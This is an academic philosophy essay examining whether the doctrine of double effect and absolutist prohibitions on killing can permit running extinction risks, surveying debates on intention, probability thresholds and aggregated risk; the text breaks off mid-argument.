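# Intended and foreseen extinction risk under the doctrine of double effect

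## The doctrine of double effect and the argument for tolerating some extinction risk

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a grave harm, such as another person's death, as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. The doctrine comes from Catholic moral theology, though some secular philosophers now defend a version of it. Philosophers call a harm *intended* when the agent aims at it as an end or as a means, and *merely foreseen* when the agent expects it, or knows it is possible, without aiming at it.

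Most applications of the doctrine come from war and medicine, such as the deaths of civilians when an air force destroys a munitions plant, or the death of a fetus when a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus. The doctrine also seems to bear on extinction risk, meaning the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an act or policy leads to the death of all human beings. Critics accuse governments with nuclear arsenals and companies that build advanced AI of running such a risk, though hardly anyone accuses them of wanting everyone to die.

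That leaves a puzzle for people who think killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences. If their prohibition covers only intended killing, a risk of extinction that nobody intends appears to fall outside it, and the remaining question is whether the reasons for running the risk are good enough. This is the argument from double effect, and it relies on the doctrine at nearly every step.

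### Aquinas on self-defence

Historians usually trace the doctrine to the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 64, a. 7) of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas had to answer Augustine, who had denied that one may kill a man to avoid being killed, unless one is a soldier or holds public office.

Aquinas writes that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects", only one of which the agent intends, while the other is "beside the intention". He claims that the agent's intention determines what moral kind of act it is. A man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, which is natural and lawful, and the attacker's death is then beside his intention. Aquinas takes Augustine's words to concern the man who intends to kill, and he agrees that a private person may not do that. He makes an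 exception for soldiers and officers of justice, who may intend to kill for the public good, provided they do not act from private hatred.

Aquinas adds that an act done with a good intention can still be unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end", as when a defender uses more violence than he needs. By proportion he means fitting the force to the purpose, whereas most later writers mean weighing a benefit against a harm.

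Scholars dispute whether this is already the modern doctrine, because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the word only for a person's ultimate end, he forbids killing an attacker for the sake of killing but allows killing him as a means of staying alive, which the later doctrine forbids. Vicente Alonso, a Jesuit, defended this reading at length in a 1937 dissertation, and several early modern theologians had held similar views. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), rejects it, partly because Aquinas makes an exception for the soldier who "intends" to kill for the public good. That soldier intends the death as a means, so the word must cover means too. This looks like a good argument, though Mangan claims only that his interpretation is the more reasonable one.

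### The four conditions

Mangan also gave the doctrine the wording that most later writers start from. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The action is not wrong in its own right: apart from its effects, it is either good or morally neutral.
2. Only the good effect belongs to what the agent intends, and the bad one lies outside it.
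3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The first condition keeps the doctrine from excusing acts that are wrong apart from their side effects. Committing perjury for a good cause, for example, is still wrong even if the harm to the defendant is a side effect.

Conditions 2 and 3 overlap a good deal, although condition 2 concerns the agent's plan and condition 3 concerns what causes what. An agent who understands his own plan, and who counts his means among the things he intends, will rarely satisfy one condition and violate the other. Mangan reports that some theological manuals list only three conditions, or even two, and leave the rest implicit.

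Writers usually take condition 4, the proportionality condition, to require that the benefit be large enough to offset the harm, though how to measure this is a hard question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* cites Peter Cataldo's report that the Catholic tradition assesses proportion along five dimensions, one of which is how certain the bad effect is. Probability therefore enters the traditional doctrine at condition 4, and a small chance of a death needs less justification than a certain death does.

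Many writers now add a minimisation requirement, under which the agent must try to reduce the unintended harm and must prefer less harmful ways to achieve the same good. An older formula in the New Catholic Encyclopedia already includes part of this requirement: the agent must obtain the good effect without the bad one if he can. In 1977 the political philosopher Michael Walzer made the requirement stricter by arguing that agents must accept extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to spare the people they would otherwise harm. For a bomber crew, that might mean a lower and more dangerous approach to the target, and regretting the casualties would not be enough.

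### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Philosophers stipulate that both raids kill the same number of people, with the same certainty, and serve the same just cause. Many people still judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly but the tactical bomber may act rightly.

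The four conditions deliver that verdict. The terror bomber fails conditions 2 and 3, because the deaths are his means: the enemy surrenders on account of them. Nothing in the tactical bomber's plan depends on a single civilian dying. *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* suggests a handy check, which is to imagine that the civilians somehow survive. The tactical raid would still have destroyed its target. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima, by contrast, would not have worked as planned if the city's inhabitants had all walked away. (The check gives murkier answers when a harm lies very close to the means, a difficulty known as the problem of closeness.)

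Whether an agent intends an effect depends on whether it is among the agent's reasons for acting, not on how the agent feels about it. *"Direct" and "Indirect"* (Finnis, Grisez and Boyle 2001) describes a spy whose house guest has discovered his treason. He is fond of her, and he is sick with disgust as he pushes her off a cliff to keep her quiet. He still intends her death, because he chose it as his means. The paper also describes company directors who close a production line, foreseeing and welcoming a financial gain that played no part in their decision. The directors do not intend the gain.

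An agent also cannot change what he intends by describing the plan to himself in kinder words. In *War and Murder*, the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1961), who firmly defended the doctrine, harshly criticizes Catholics who thought a bomber could make the destruction of a city lawful by "directing" his intention elsewhere. She compares this to making a little speech to oneself. If the bomber chooses killing the inhabitants as his means, he intends to kill them, whatever he tells himself.

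### Why absolutists need the doctrine

Absolutism is the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences of refraining from them. Nagel (1972) discusses it in *War and Massacre*, an essay prompted by American conduct in Vietnam. His main example is murder, which he defines as the deliberate killing of the harmless. Nagel expects absolutists to pursue good consequences unless that would require a forbidden act. On his account, absolutism requires us never to commit murder but doesn't require us to prevent it by any means necessary, so someone who commits one murder to prevent ten has broken the rule.

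A simpler rule that forbade causing any innocent person's death would rule out a great deal, including risky surgery and almost any military action near civilians. It would also rule out mass vaccination, since a health official who starts a campaign can foresee that the vaccine itself will kill a few people.

Nagel's own objection is that the simpler rule is incoherent. Sometimes a person can control who will die but not whether anyone will, as when there is only one dose of medicine for two patients, or too few lifeboats. If the rule forbids whatever results in an innocent death, then every option in such a case is wrong.

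The natural-law philosopher Joseph Boyle made a broader version of the point in "Who Is Entitled to Double Effect?" (1991), and Moschella (2023) draws on him in restating it in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. On their theory, there are several basic human goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, and nobody may intentionally damage any of them. A ban on all damage to these goods would be impossible to follow, because every choice in favour of one neglects another. In Moschella's example, someone who turns down dinner with friends to finish a paper does a little damage to friendship. An absolute prohibition can therefore cover only some damage, and on this theory it covers the damage that the agent intends.

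Anscombe had a different worry, that absolute prohibitions would collapse into calculation. Suppose a tyrant will kill an innocent man unless I do something wicked. If I am answerable for the foreseen results of refusing in just the way I am answerable for my own deeds, then refusing makes me the man's murderer. Both of my options are then murder or something like it, and I can only weigh one evil against the other.

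These arguments show that an absolutist needs a prohibition narrower than "do not cause death", but they give weaker support for basing it on intention. Nagel himself has doubts about doing so. He considers the bombing of a village in which twenty of the hundred inhabitants are guerrillas, and he notes that a clever defender could call the other eighty deaths a side effect. He prefers a rougher distinction between what we do to people and what merely happens to them as a result of what we do, and he thinks it clear that the bomber slaughters the villagers. An absolutist who follows Nagel here might condemn some killings that the doctrine of double effect would judge only by proportionality.

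### The version without absolutes

Boyle went further and claimed that absolutism and the doctrine of double effect depend on each other. According to *One Person's Modus Ponens* (1997), he held that anyone who rejects the absolutist framework is not entitled to use the doctrine. In *Conceptions of morality and the doctrine of double effect* (1991), Nelson agrees that Boyle's theory requires the doctrine but does not think Boyle has shown that the doctrine belongs only to his form of absolutism.

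Nelson seems right about that, since the doctrine has a coherent non-absolute version. On this version, causing a harm as a means may require a stronger reason than causing the same harm as a side effect. For example, if saving a hundred lives would justify a raid that kills ten civilians as a side effect, killing ten civilians as a means might require saving a thousand. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a view of this kind. He held that harm needs more benefit to offset it when it comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in his plans than when it reaches them in other ways.

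For someone who accepts only the non-absolute version of the doctrine, running an extinction risk is not absolutely prohibited. Whether the risk is intended or only foreseen affects how strong the case for running it has to be. The resulting argument is less dramatic and can go wrong in fewer ways.

### Two confusions

People often run the distinction between intending and foreseeing together with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The two cut across each other, as a few cases make plain:

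| | Death intended | Death merely foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing** | A pilot kills civilians to break morale | A pilot kills civilians while destroying a base |
| **Allowing** | A doctor withholds treatment so that the patient will die | A doctor withholds treatment to spare the patient its burdens, knowing that the patient will die |

Medical ethicists debate cases in the bottom row, where harm is allowed rather than done. *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only*, for instance, defends the claim that doctors may withhold life-sustaining treatment only when they do not intend the patient's death. Both distinctions can matter at once. On Quinn's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes, people have a stronger right against others doing them harm than against others allowing it, so doing harm takes much more to justify. If someone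 builds and releases a dangerous technology, describing the possible deaths as merely foreseen moves the case into the right-hand column, but the case stays in the top row because any resulting deaths would still be harm done rather than allowed.

No serious version of the doctrine implies that an agent may cause a harm just because it is unintended. Thinking otherwise is the more tempting of the two confusions, and the more dangerous one for extinction risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may sincerely intend only to relieve pain, but the act is still indefensible. Moschella's example is an army that bombs a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city. The civilian deaths are unintended, but she condemns the raid for its "wanton disregard"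 of the people who live there.

Finnis and colleagues isolate the point with a case that, unlike the others, involves a risk of death rather than a certainty. A man who has been drinking drives home from a party to save the cost of a cab, and he runs someone down. He never intended to hit anybody, but he is responsible because he accepted the risk for a bad reason. In a second version, his hostess has had a heart attack, and he drives in the same condition to get her to hospital. The danger to others on the road is the same and is a side effect in both versions, yet the second choice may well be reasonable.

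Aquinas partly anticipated this. In his article on killing by chance, which follows the one on self-defence, he says that a man who pursues a lawful occupation with due care is not guilty if someone dies as a result. If he neglects due care, he "does not escape being guilty of murder". Many modern users of the doctrine would judge unintended killing less harshly.

### The argument from double effect

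Uncertainty gives absolutists one more reason to want the doctrine's help. Nearly everything people do carries some chance of killing someone, and Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that absolute theories which confront such chances are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Confining the prohibition to intended killing looks like a way out. Applied to extinction, the reasoning goes like this:

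1. The absolute prohibition on killing covers only intended killing.
2. People who run a risk of human extinction for the sake of a good end do not intend extinction.
3. It is permissible to cause or risk an unintended harm when the harm is proportionate to the good and the agent has minimised it.
4. Some extinction risks meet that test.

Therefore, some extinction risks are permissible, and the absolute prohibition on killing does not stand in the way.

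Premises 1 and 2 exempt the risk from the prohibition, and premises 3 and 4 then make it permissible. An opponent who accepts premises 1 and 2 has conceded only that running the risk is not murder. It could still be a grave wrong of another kind, as the drunk driver's was. The argument also assumes Mangan's condition 1, that the act is acceptable in itself. A project that depended on fraud, for example, would fail this condition, so the question of proportion would not arise.

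The conclusion is modest in one respect, since it does not say which risks pass, or how large they may be.

Premise 1 fails if the prohibition also covers some unintended killing, such as killing that the agent knows is certain or very likely. Premise 2 fails if the deaths, or exposing people to the danger of death, are part of the agent's means. It looks secure at first sight. Finnis and colleagues say that a man who takes a blood-pressure drug with a rare lethal side effect does not intend the risk, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists organisational failure and competitive deployment among the routes to an AI catastrophe that require no intention to harm humanity. Premise 3 fails if permissibility requires more than proportion and minimisation, such as the consent of the people at risk, or if some harms are so grave that no reason could be proportionate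 to them. Premise 4 fails if no achievable good is weighty enough to set against the death of everyone, or if the agent could achieve the same good more safely but declines to because the safer way is slower or costs more.

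## Why absolute prohibitions have trouble with probabilities

An absolutist who holds that killing the innocent is always wrong will condemn an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a government with a nuclear arsenal has some chance of helping to kill everyone and a larger chance of killing nobody. It is less clear what an absolute prohibition implies about an act that only might break it, which philosophers call the problem of risk. It helps to address this problem before asking whether the prohibition covers only intended killing.

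### The skier and three possible answers

Much of the recent debate goes back to an example in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier heading down a slope is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting the skier dead. He believes that one may kill a person who is trying to murder others, but that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith ask whether he may shoot when he cannot tell if the skier is a murderer or simply hasn't noticed the people below.

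The example only works for absolutists who would spare a skier who is unwittingly about to kill ten people. Huemer notes that many absolutists, including Anscombe, would not spare the skier, and he prefers an example from the courts. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, yet no court is completely certain that a defendant is guilty.

Huemer also puts the problem in general terms. Suppose that acts of some kind K are wrong regardless of the consequences, and that a particular act has probability p, on the agent's evidence, of being of kind K. The absolutist seems to have three options:

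- **Zero risk tolerance.** The act is wrong whenever p is above 0, however much good it would do.
- **Maximal risk tolerance.** The prohibition applies only when p is 1. Below that, good enough consequences can justify the act.
- **A risk threshold.** There is some probability t between 0 and 1. Above t the act is wrong whatever the consequences, and below t the consequences can justify it.

An absolute prohibition that tolerates no risk of violation forbids far too much. Any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so someone who treated promise-keeping as absolute would have to conclude that every act is wrong. An absolute ban on killing has a similar problem. Huemer points out in a later essay, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, that anyone might unknowingly be carrying a deadly disease, so the ban would forbid people from going near each other.

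Maximal risk tolerance has the opposite fault. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. A marksman who was 99% sure that the skier was innocent would still be allowed to shoot him if enough lives were at stake. Nobody is likely to be certain in advance that a project will kill every human being, so such a prohibition would be useless against extinction risk.

### What happens when the risks add up

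The remaining option is a probability threshold, which looks like a sensible compromise and is roughly what criminal courts use in practice. One complaint is that any particular figure is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why going to a ball game should be fine when there is a 27% chance that it breaks a promise, but strictly prohibited when the chance is 28%. The objection is awkward, but I don't think it refutes the threshold, since many reasonable rules need a cutoff somewhere. Repeated risks are a more serious problem.

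Huemer gives an example in which t is 5% and a jury convicts two defendants, each of whom has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each conviction is below the threshold. But the chance that both defendants are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance that the jury has punished at least one innocent person. The two convictions together are over the threshold, so the jury may convict either defendant but not both.

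This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". On this principle, if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent also performs the other, then the agent may perform both. A bomb-disposal officer may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, while cutting both would set it off. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is not permissible once she has cut the blue one. The two convictions don't interfere with each other in this way.

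Keeping each risk very small only postpones the problem:

| Number of independent acts | Risk that each act is forbidden | Risk that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.84% |
| 51 | 0.1% | 4.97% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 5.07% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% |

In the series of acts that each carry a 0.1% risk, the fifty-second act raises the total risk above 5%, although it is no different from the fifty-one before it.

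The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that each agent has a total allowance of risk. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Even a system that punished only people whose chance of innocence was below a thousandth of t would almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. It is also unclear whose acts to count. If all juries share one allowance, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as the trials go on. If each jury has its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% confidence in its next case, where a new jury would need only 95%.

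A cap on total risk looks less absurd for extinction than for courts. Most people accept that a court system will sometimes convict an innocent person and carry on, but nobody accepts near-certain extinction to keep an institution going. Deciding whose acts to count is just as awkward, however. If ten governments each have a 5% allowance and use all of it on independent risks, the chance of extinction is about 40%. If they share a single 5%, the first government to use it up makes the same conduct absolutely wrong for the other nine.

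### Counting risk person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch give a more interesting reply to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They base moral constraints on the status of individual persons, and they deny that a sum of persons has a status of its own. Suppose two skiers on separate paths each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each can object only to his own 4% risk, and there is no combined person who can object to the 7.84% chance that at least one of them is innocent. On this view, the marksman may therefore shoot both skiers, and a jury may convict both defendants.

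Huemer considers a rule that forbids anyone from imposing on any one individual a risk greater than t of having their rights violated, but lets good consequences justify a risk below t. His counterexample, "War Options", sets t at 10%. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end the war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Danger to innocent people | Highest risk to any one innocent person |
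|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% chance that he is an innocent non-combatant | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building that holds 500 people | 10% chance that all 500 are innocent | 10% |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it | Certain death for a million innocent people | 10% |

The rule prohibits only shooting the brother. If Joe had to choose between that and destroying a city, the rule would require him to destroy the city.

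A defender could answer that Joe would be killing a million innocent people on purpose whichever city the computer picked, and that this is forbidden on other grounds. That verdict is surely right, but it doesn't follow from the person-by-person rule, which covers only the risk to each individual. If the defender adds a second rule that counts the certainty of killing someone, he needs to explain why the same rule doesn't require closing the courts, which are certain to punish someone innocent.

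Huemer briefly mentions another gap in the reply, which matters more for extinction than War Options does. If two acts impose independent risks on the same person, each just below t, that person's combined risk is above t, and the original problem returns. Huemer allows that this may seem less troubling than the original problem, because cases in which one person bears several risks are rarer than cases in which the risks fall on different people.

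Repeated extinction risks all fall on the same people. A hundred drug trials, each with a 0.1% chance of killing its one volunteer, have a 9.5% chance of killing somebody, but no volunteer runs a risk above 0.1%. A hundred experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, have a 9.5% chance of killing everybody, and each person alive runs that whole risk. Counting risk person by person therefore allows the courts and the drug trials, but for extinction it gives the same answer as counting the total risk. If the prohibition applies above, say, 5%, two acts that each carry a 4% risk of extinction are still permissible separately and forbidden as a pair.

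One way to keep individual risks down is to go slowly. If the experiments took two centuries, nobody would live through all of them, so no one person's risk would reach 9.5%. It would be strange to take much comfort in this, since the chance that humanity dies out over the two centuries would be the same.

The reply also makes it harder to ignore what other agents do. Someone who already faces a 4% risk of death from one government's programme has as much reason to mind another 4% from a different government as from the same one. A defender of the reply could insist that each agent answers only for its own acts, but that fits poorly with a view that starts from the person at risk.

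### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary by deriving one from a principle that is very hard to reject, which is that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, if one ticket pays $1 when a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 when it lands tails, the second ticket dominates the first, because both are equally likely to pay at least $1 but only the second can pay $2.

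In Tarsney's example, someone can go to a ball game or help his friend Petunia paint her house, and he is not sure whether he promised to help. The game is worth +20 to him and painting is worth +5. To represent the absolute duty, keeping the promise counts as +∞ and breaking it as −∞. If p is the probability that he promised, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Painting is certain to be worth at least +5. The game reaches that level with probability 1 − p.
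2. Painting is worth +∞ with probability p. The game never is.
3. Painting is worth at least +20 only if he promised, so with probability p. The game reaches +20 only if he did not, so with probability 1 − p.

Painting is ahead in steps 1 and 2 for any p above zero. It therefore dominates if and only if it is not behind in step 3, which requires p to be at least 0.5. Tarsney notes that the same threshold has a history in Catholic moral theology, in probabiliorism, the view that one may take a moral risk only if wrongdoing is less likely than not.

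A threshold of one half is much too high for killing. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not stop worrying about punishing an innocent person just because the chance is 49% rather than 51%, and he presents his result as a minimum requirement that other principles may add to. He also shows that the threshold falls when the agent is unsure that the risky option is better. A one-in-three chance that the home team loses lowers it to 40%, and enough background uncertainty can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. This is welcome for extinction risks, but it also means that dominance alone does not determine a single threshold.

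The simple derivation has another weakness, which is that it assigns infinite positive value to doing one's duty. That might pass for keeping a promise. It is odd for not killing, since a man who spends the afternoon in bed has killed nobody and has hardly done something infinitely good. Suppose instead that refraining from killing is merely neutral. The risky option then has some chance of a good result that the safe option cannot match, so the safe option dominates only when the killing is certain. (Tarsney says that his more elaborate version, with background uncertainty, no longer needs both assumptions about infinite value.)

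To deal with repetition, Tarsney proposes that the threshold applies only to single choices, and that a combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. The marksman may then shoot both skiers. Jackson and Smith had already raised an objection to this, in which the marksman is so good a shot that he can kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement. But if the *only* way to shoot either skier is to shoot both, he makes just one choice, which is forbidden because its risk is over the threshold. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive.

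A large project can exceed a risk threshold even when each of its steps falls below it. Suppose a programme has a hundred steps, each with an independent 0.1% risk of extinction, and any choice that carries a risk above 5% is forbidden. A board that approves the steps one at a time, and is free to stop after any of them, never makes a forbidden choice. If the board had to approve or reject the whole programme in one vote, approval would be forbidden because the total risk is about 9.5%. The people at risk have no obvious reason to care whether the board votes once or a hundred times.

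Tarsney thinks absolutists must accept something like this wherever they draw the line, and he uses a sequence of cases to show why. In the first, a woman runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is permissible, then presumably a thousand people may each do the same, or one woman may do it a thousand times, whether over her life, all at once, or with a single button that triggers all thousand acts. In the next case, which is only slightly different, that button is her only option. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten people will die, and in the last case she also knows their names. She is now killing ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is where the single button becomes her only option. I find it hard to see what changes morally at that point, though the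 other places to stop are no better.

### Putting the prohibition into the numbers

Other defenders of absolutism first decide how much a violation counts, then derive a threshold from that. The simplest proposal is to assign every violation infinite negative value. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that this fails because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. A careful drive to work, which carries a small chance of killing someone, would therefore be exactly as bad as a deliberate murder.

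Huemer recommends giving violations a finite weight W instead, so that a probability p of a violation has weight p × W. This abandons absolutism, since enough good can outweigh any finite weight. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, shows that large finite weights also cause problems. Suppose that breaking some constraint is worse than a million deaths. Then a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than ten thousand deaths, so a person who is 99% sure that an act is innocent must let ten thousand people die rather than perform it. Pruss discusses doubts about whether a constraint exists, but the same arithmetic applies to doubts about whether an act would break one.

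Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. According to Barrington, they do this by capping the total value of lesser goods. If killing someone has a value of −10 million, and all the lesser goods in the world together can never be worth more than 1,000, then no amount of these goods can justify a risk of killing above 1,000 in 10 million, or 1 in 10,000.

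Capping the benefits handles repeated acts better than one might expect. Suppose the cap is 1,000, and two acts each have an expected disvalue of 800 from possible killings and would each produce benefits worth 900 on its own. Either act is permissible alone. After the first, though, the second can add at most 100 in benefits, which no longer outweighs its expected disvalue. The Two Rights principle survives, because the second act is not permissible "whether or not" the agent performs the first. But the agent again has a limited allowance for risky acts, and whether an act is right depends on how much good there already is.

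Barrington objects to the ceiling itself. Suppose the value of saving lives also has a ceiling, to keep it below the duty not to kill. If a charity president is about to save five million people, the total value is already near the ceiling, so saving one more life would add almost nothing, and he should prefer an extra dollar to saving that life.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that an absolutist cannot solve this problem by assessing each act in isolation. Any absolutist theory that assesses acts this way will treat morally equivalent acts differently if it permits some risks, forbids others that fall short of certainty, and always gives a verdict. The proof applies to thresholds for probability, expected harm and variance. He proposes making the prohibition depend on the alternatives, for example by forbidding acts that fail to minimise a certain kind of wrongfulness. His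 thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), also relaxes the axiom of decision theory that would otherwise make every consideration open to trade-offs.

Comparing alternatives seems right for extinction, where a safer way of getting the same benefit ought to matter a great deal. But the comparison can become too strict. If avoiding violations always comes first, and consequences only break ties, the agent must choose the smallest available risk of killing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, pictured such people as "huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

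Absolutists could respond by ignoring very small probabilities, but Barrington offers a case against that too. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians, and each ignores probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he cannot ignore the danger. Doris's missile has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. Someone who ignores small probabilities also treats a small risk of killing one person the same as an equally small risk of killing billions.

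Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, applies the threshold to the expected amount of wrongdoing rather than to its probability. The agent discards every option whose expected violations are too great, then picks the best of the rest. If a killing counts as −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, the agent may run a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of killing one person. A later paper, *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), recommends training AI systems to obey absolute constraints and uses a simpler relative of this theory that rounds small expected violations to zero. Barrington adds that the rounding should become stricter once an agent has run some risk, which again gives the agent a limited allowance of risk. Otherwise, the agent could split a forbidden killing into many small permissible chances of it.

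This approach is the most promising one for extinction because it takes account of how many people would die, but it may give that number too much weight. On the same illustrative numbers, the largest permissible risk of killing eight billion people is about 1 in 80 trillion. That limit would prohibit every extinction risk that anyone seriously debates, but it might also prohibit much else. It is hard to be confident that building a new airport, or making a clumsy remark at a summit, has less than a 1 in 80 trillion chance of contributing to human extinction. If every option fails the test, the agent needs a further rule, and Barrington leaves open what that rule should be. An absolutist could loosen the threshold or give additional deaths less weight, but would then need to justify those numbers.

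Barrington describes a man pointing a gun at a woman. The gun has 100 chambers, 99 of them loaded, and he would save many people if he pulled the trigger and the empty chamber came up. He is forbidden to pull it. But suppose he tosses fourteen coins and resolves to pull the trigger only if they all land heads. His chance of killing her is now about 1 in 16,500, which is below the 1 in 10,000 limit, so enough expected good could justify the plan. If all fourteen coins do land heads, the plan has him shoot someone he is almost sure to kill. Barrington suspects that any absolutist who permits small risks will face this problem, and finds the result difficult to justify.

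All of these theories allow that the prohibition might cover accidental killing, so they need a probability threshold to permit driving to work. An absolutist who forbids only intended killing seems to need no threshold in that case, although Huemer doubts that this solves the problem so easily, as do Jackson and Smith. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects multiplying probabilities by values, the step that gives rise to the problem.

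## Whether limiting the prohibition to intended killing solves the problem

A total ban on risking an innocent death would forbid almost everything, but far fewer acts have any chance of being an *intended* killing. Huemer gives the example of a military pilot who cannot know whether his bombs will kill civilians but may be certain that he isn't trying to kill any. If people can be certain of their own intentions, an absolutist can forbid any act that might be an intended killing and still let people drive to work, vaccinate children and bomb munitions factories.

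Limiting the prohibition to intended killing would also keep small risks from adding up to a forbidden one. A driver who makes a thousand trips risks killing a pedestrian by accident on each of them, but if no single trip has any chance of being an intended killing, the thousand trips together have none either.

The first premise of the argument from double effect is that the absolute prohibition covers only intended killing, so the argument would be much stronger if this limit solved the problem. The limit can fail to solve it when the agent is unsure what he intends, or when he knows what he intends but is unsure whom he is killing.

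### Uncertainty about one's own intentions

Jackson and Smith reject limiting the prohibition to intended killing because nobody has infallible knowledge of his own mental states, which they think is especially obvious for intentions. Huemer explains that the objection applies even if the agent doesn't believe in unconscious intentions, as long as they might exist and he might have one if they do. Suppose a surgeon thinks there is a 10% chance that people have unconscious intentions to kill, and a one-in-a-million chance that, if so, she has one towards her patient. Her operation then has a one-in-ten-million chance of being an intended killing, so a ban that tolerates no such risk forbids it.

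As a simple repair, Huemer suggests limiting the prohibition to conscious intentions. The drawback is that a nurse whose unconscious malice does guide her actions would no longer violate it. Anscombe's bomber still would, whatever he tells himself about his intentions, because he has consciously chosen the deaths as his means.

Even conscious intentions can be unclear. A doctor who raises a dying patient's morphine, and who will be relieved when the patient dies, may not know whether she is treating the pain or ending the life. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, replies that Jackson and Smith wrongly treat "I will intend to kill" as one possible outcome of a choice, with a probability attached to it. On his view, people choose *by* acting with an intention, and moral rules apply to what they do intentionally, not to what they believe about it afterwards. A runner who is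 barely trying to move his legs may think he is trying for a seven-minute mile, but his mistake does not change what he is doing.

That seems right as an account of who has broken the rule. It is less helpful to the doctor, who wants to know before she acts whether she would be breaking it. Unlike a person holding a gun that may be loaded, she can settle the question by deciding what she intends. She could work out the dose that the pain requires and resolve to give no more.

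Chappell's *What Have I Done?* (2013) also challenges the idea of private certainty about one's intentions. Chappell thinks people have overused double effect because they assume that intentions are an inner matter. Chappell holds that what someone does intentionally depends on "our ordinary shared understanding" of what counts as doing that kind of thing, and that neither foresight nor a high probability of the result is the right test. If so, the pilot has less authority over his own intentions than the proposal assumes. But the remaining doubt about what he intends hardly seems like a one-in-ten-million chance, and other people can often resolve it for him.

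Little of this matters for extinction. A minister or a chief executive may have unclear motives, but hardly anyone who worries about their projects fears that they are secretly trying to kill everybody, so an absolutist can adopt Huemer's repair and lose very little.

### Uncertainty about the victim

Huemer's other objection is more serious. Most absolutists who forbid the intentional killing of innocent people allow some intentional killing of people who aren't innocent, such as murderous attackers. An agent may then be certain that he intends to kill a particular person but have no idea whether that person is innocent. The marksman with the skier in his sights knows what he himself intends but not what the skier intends, so he still needs to know how likely innocence must be before the ban applies. The possible answers are the same as before (any chance at all, only certainty, or some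 threshold), and they have the same faults.

Lazar draws the same distinction between the probability that an act will kill someone and the probability that the person it kills is not liable to be killed. He argues that the agent's own probabilities matter in both cases, even when the killing is intentional. Limiting the prohibition to intended killing therefore helps in the driver's case but not in the marksman's.

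An absolutist could try to make innocence part of the intention. Philosophers commonly say that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus, for example, intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother. Jackson and Smith consider a principle that forbids performing an act under the description "intentionally killing someone innocent", and conclude that it fails. Huemer says he does not understand their principle and substitutes one on which an act is wrong whenever it is intentional under the description "harming someone innocent". The marksman could then shoot without worrying about probabilities, because he is trying to stop an avalanche, not to harm someone innocent.

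What this principle forbids depends on what makes an act intentional under a description. Huemer tries three accounts, and imagines how the terror bomber could defend himself under each of them:

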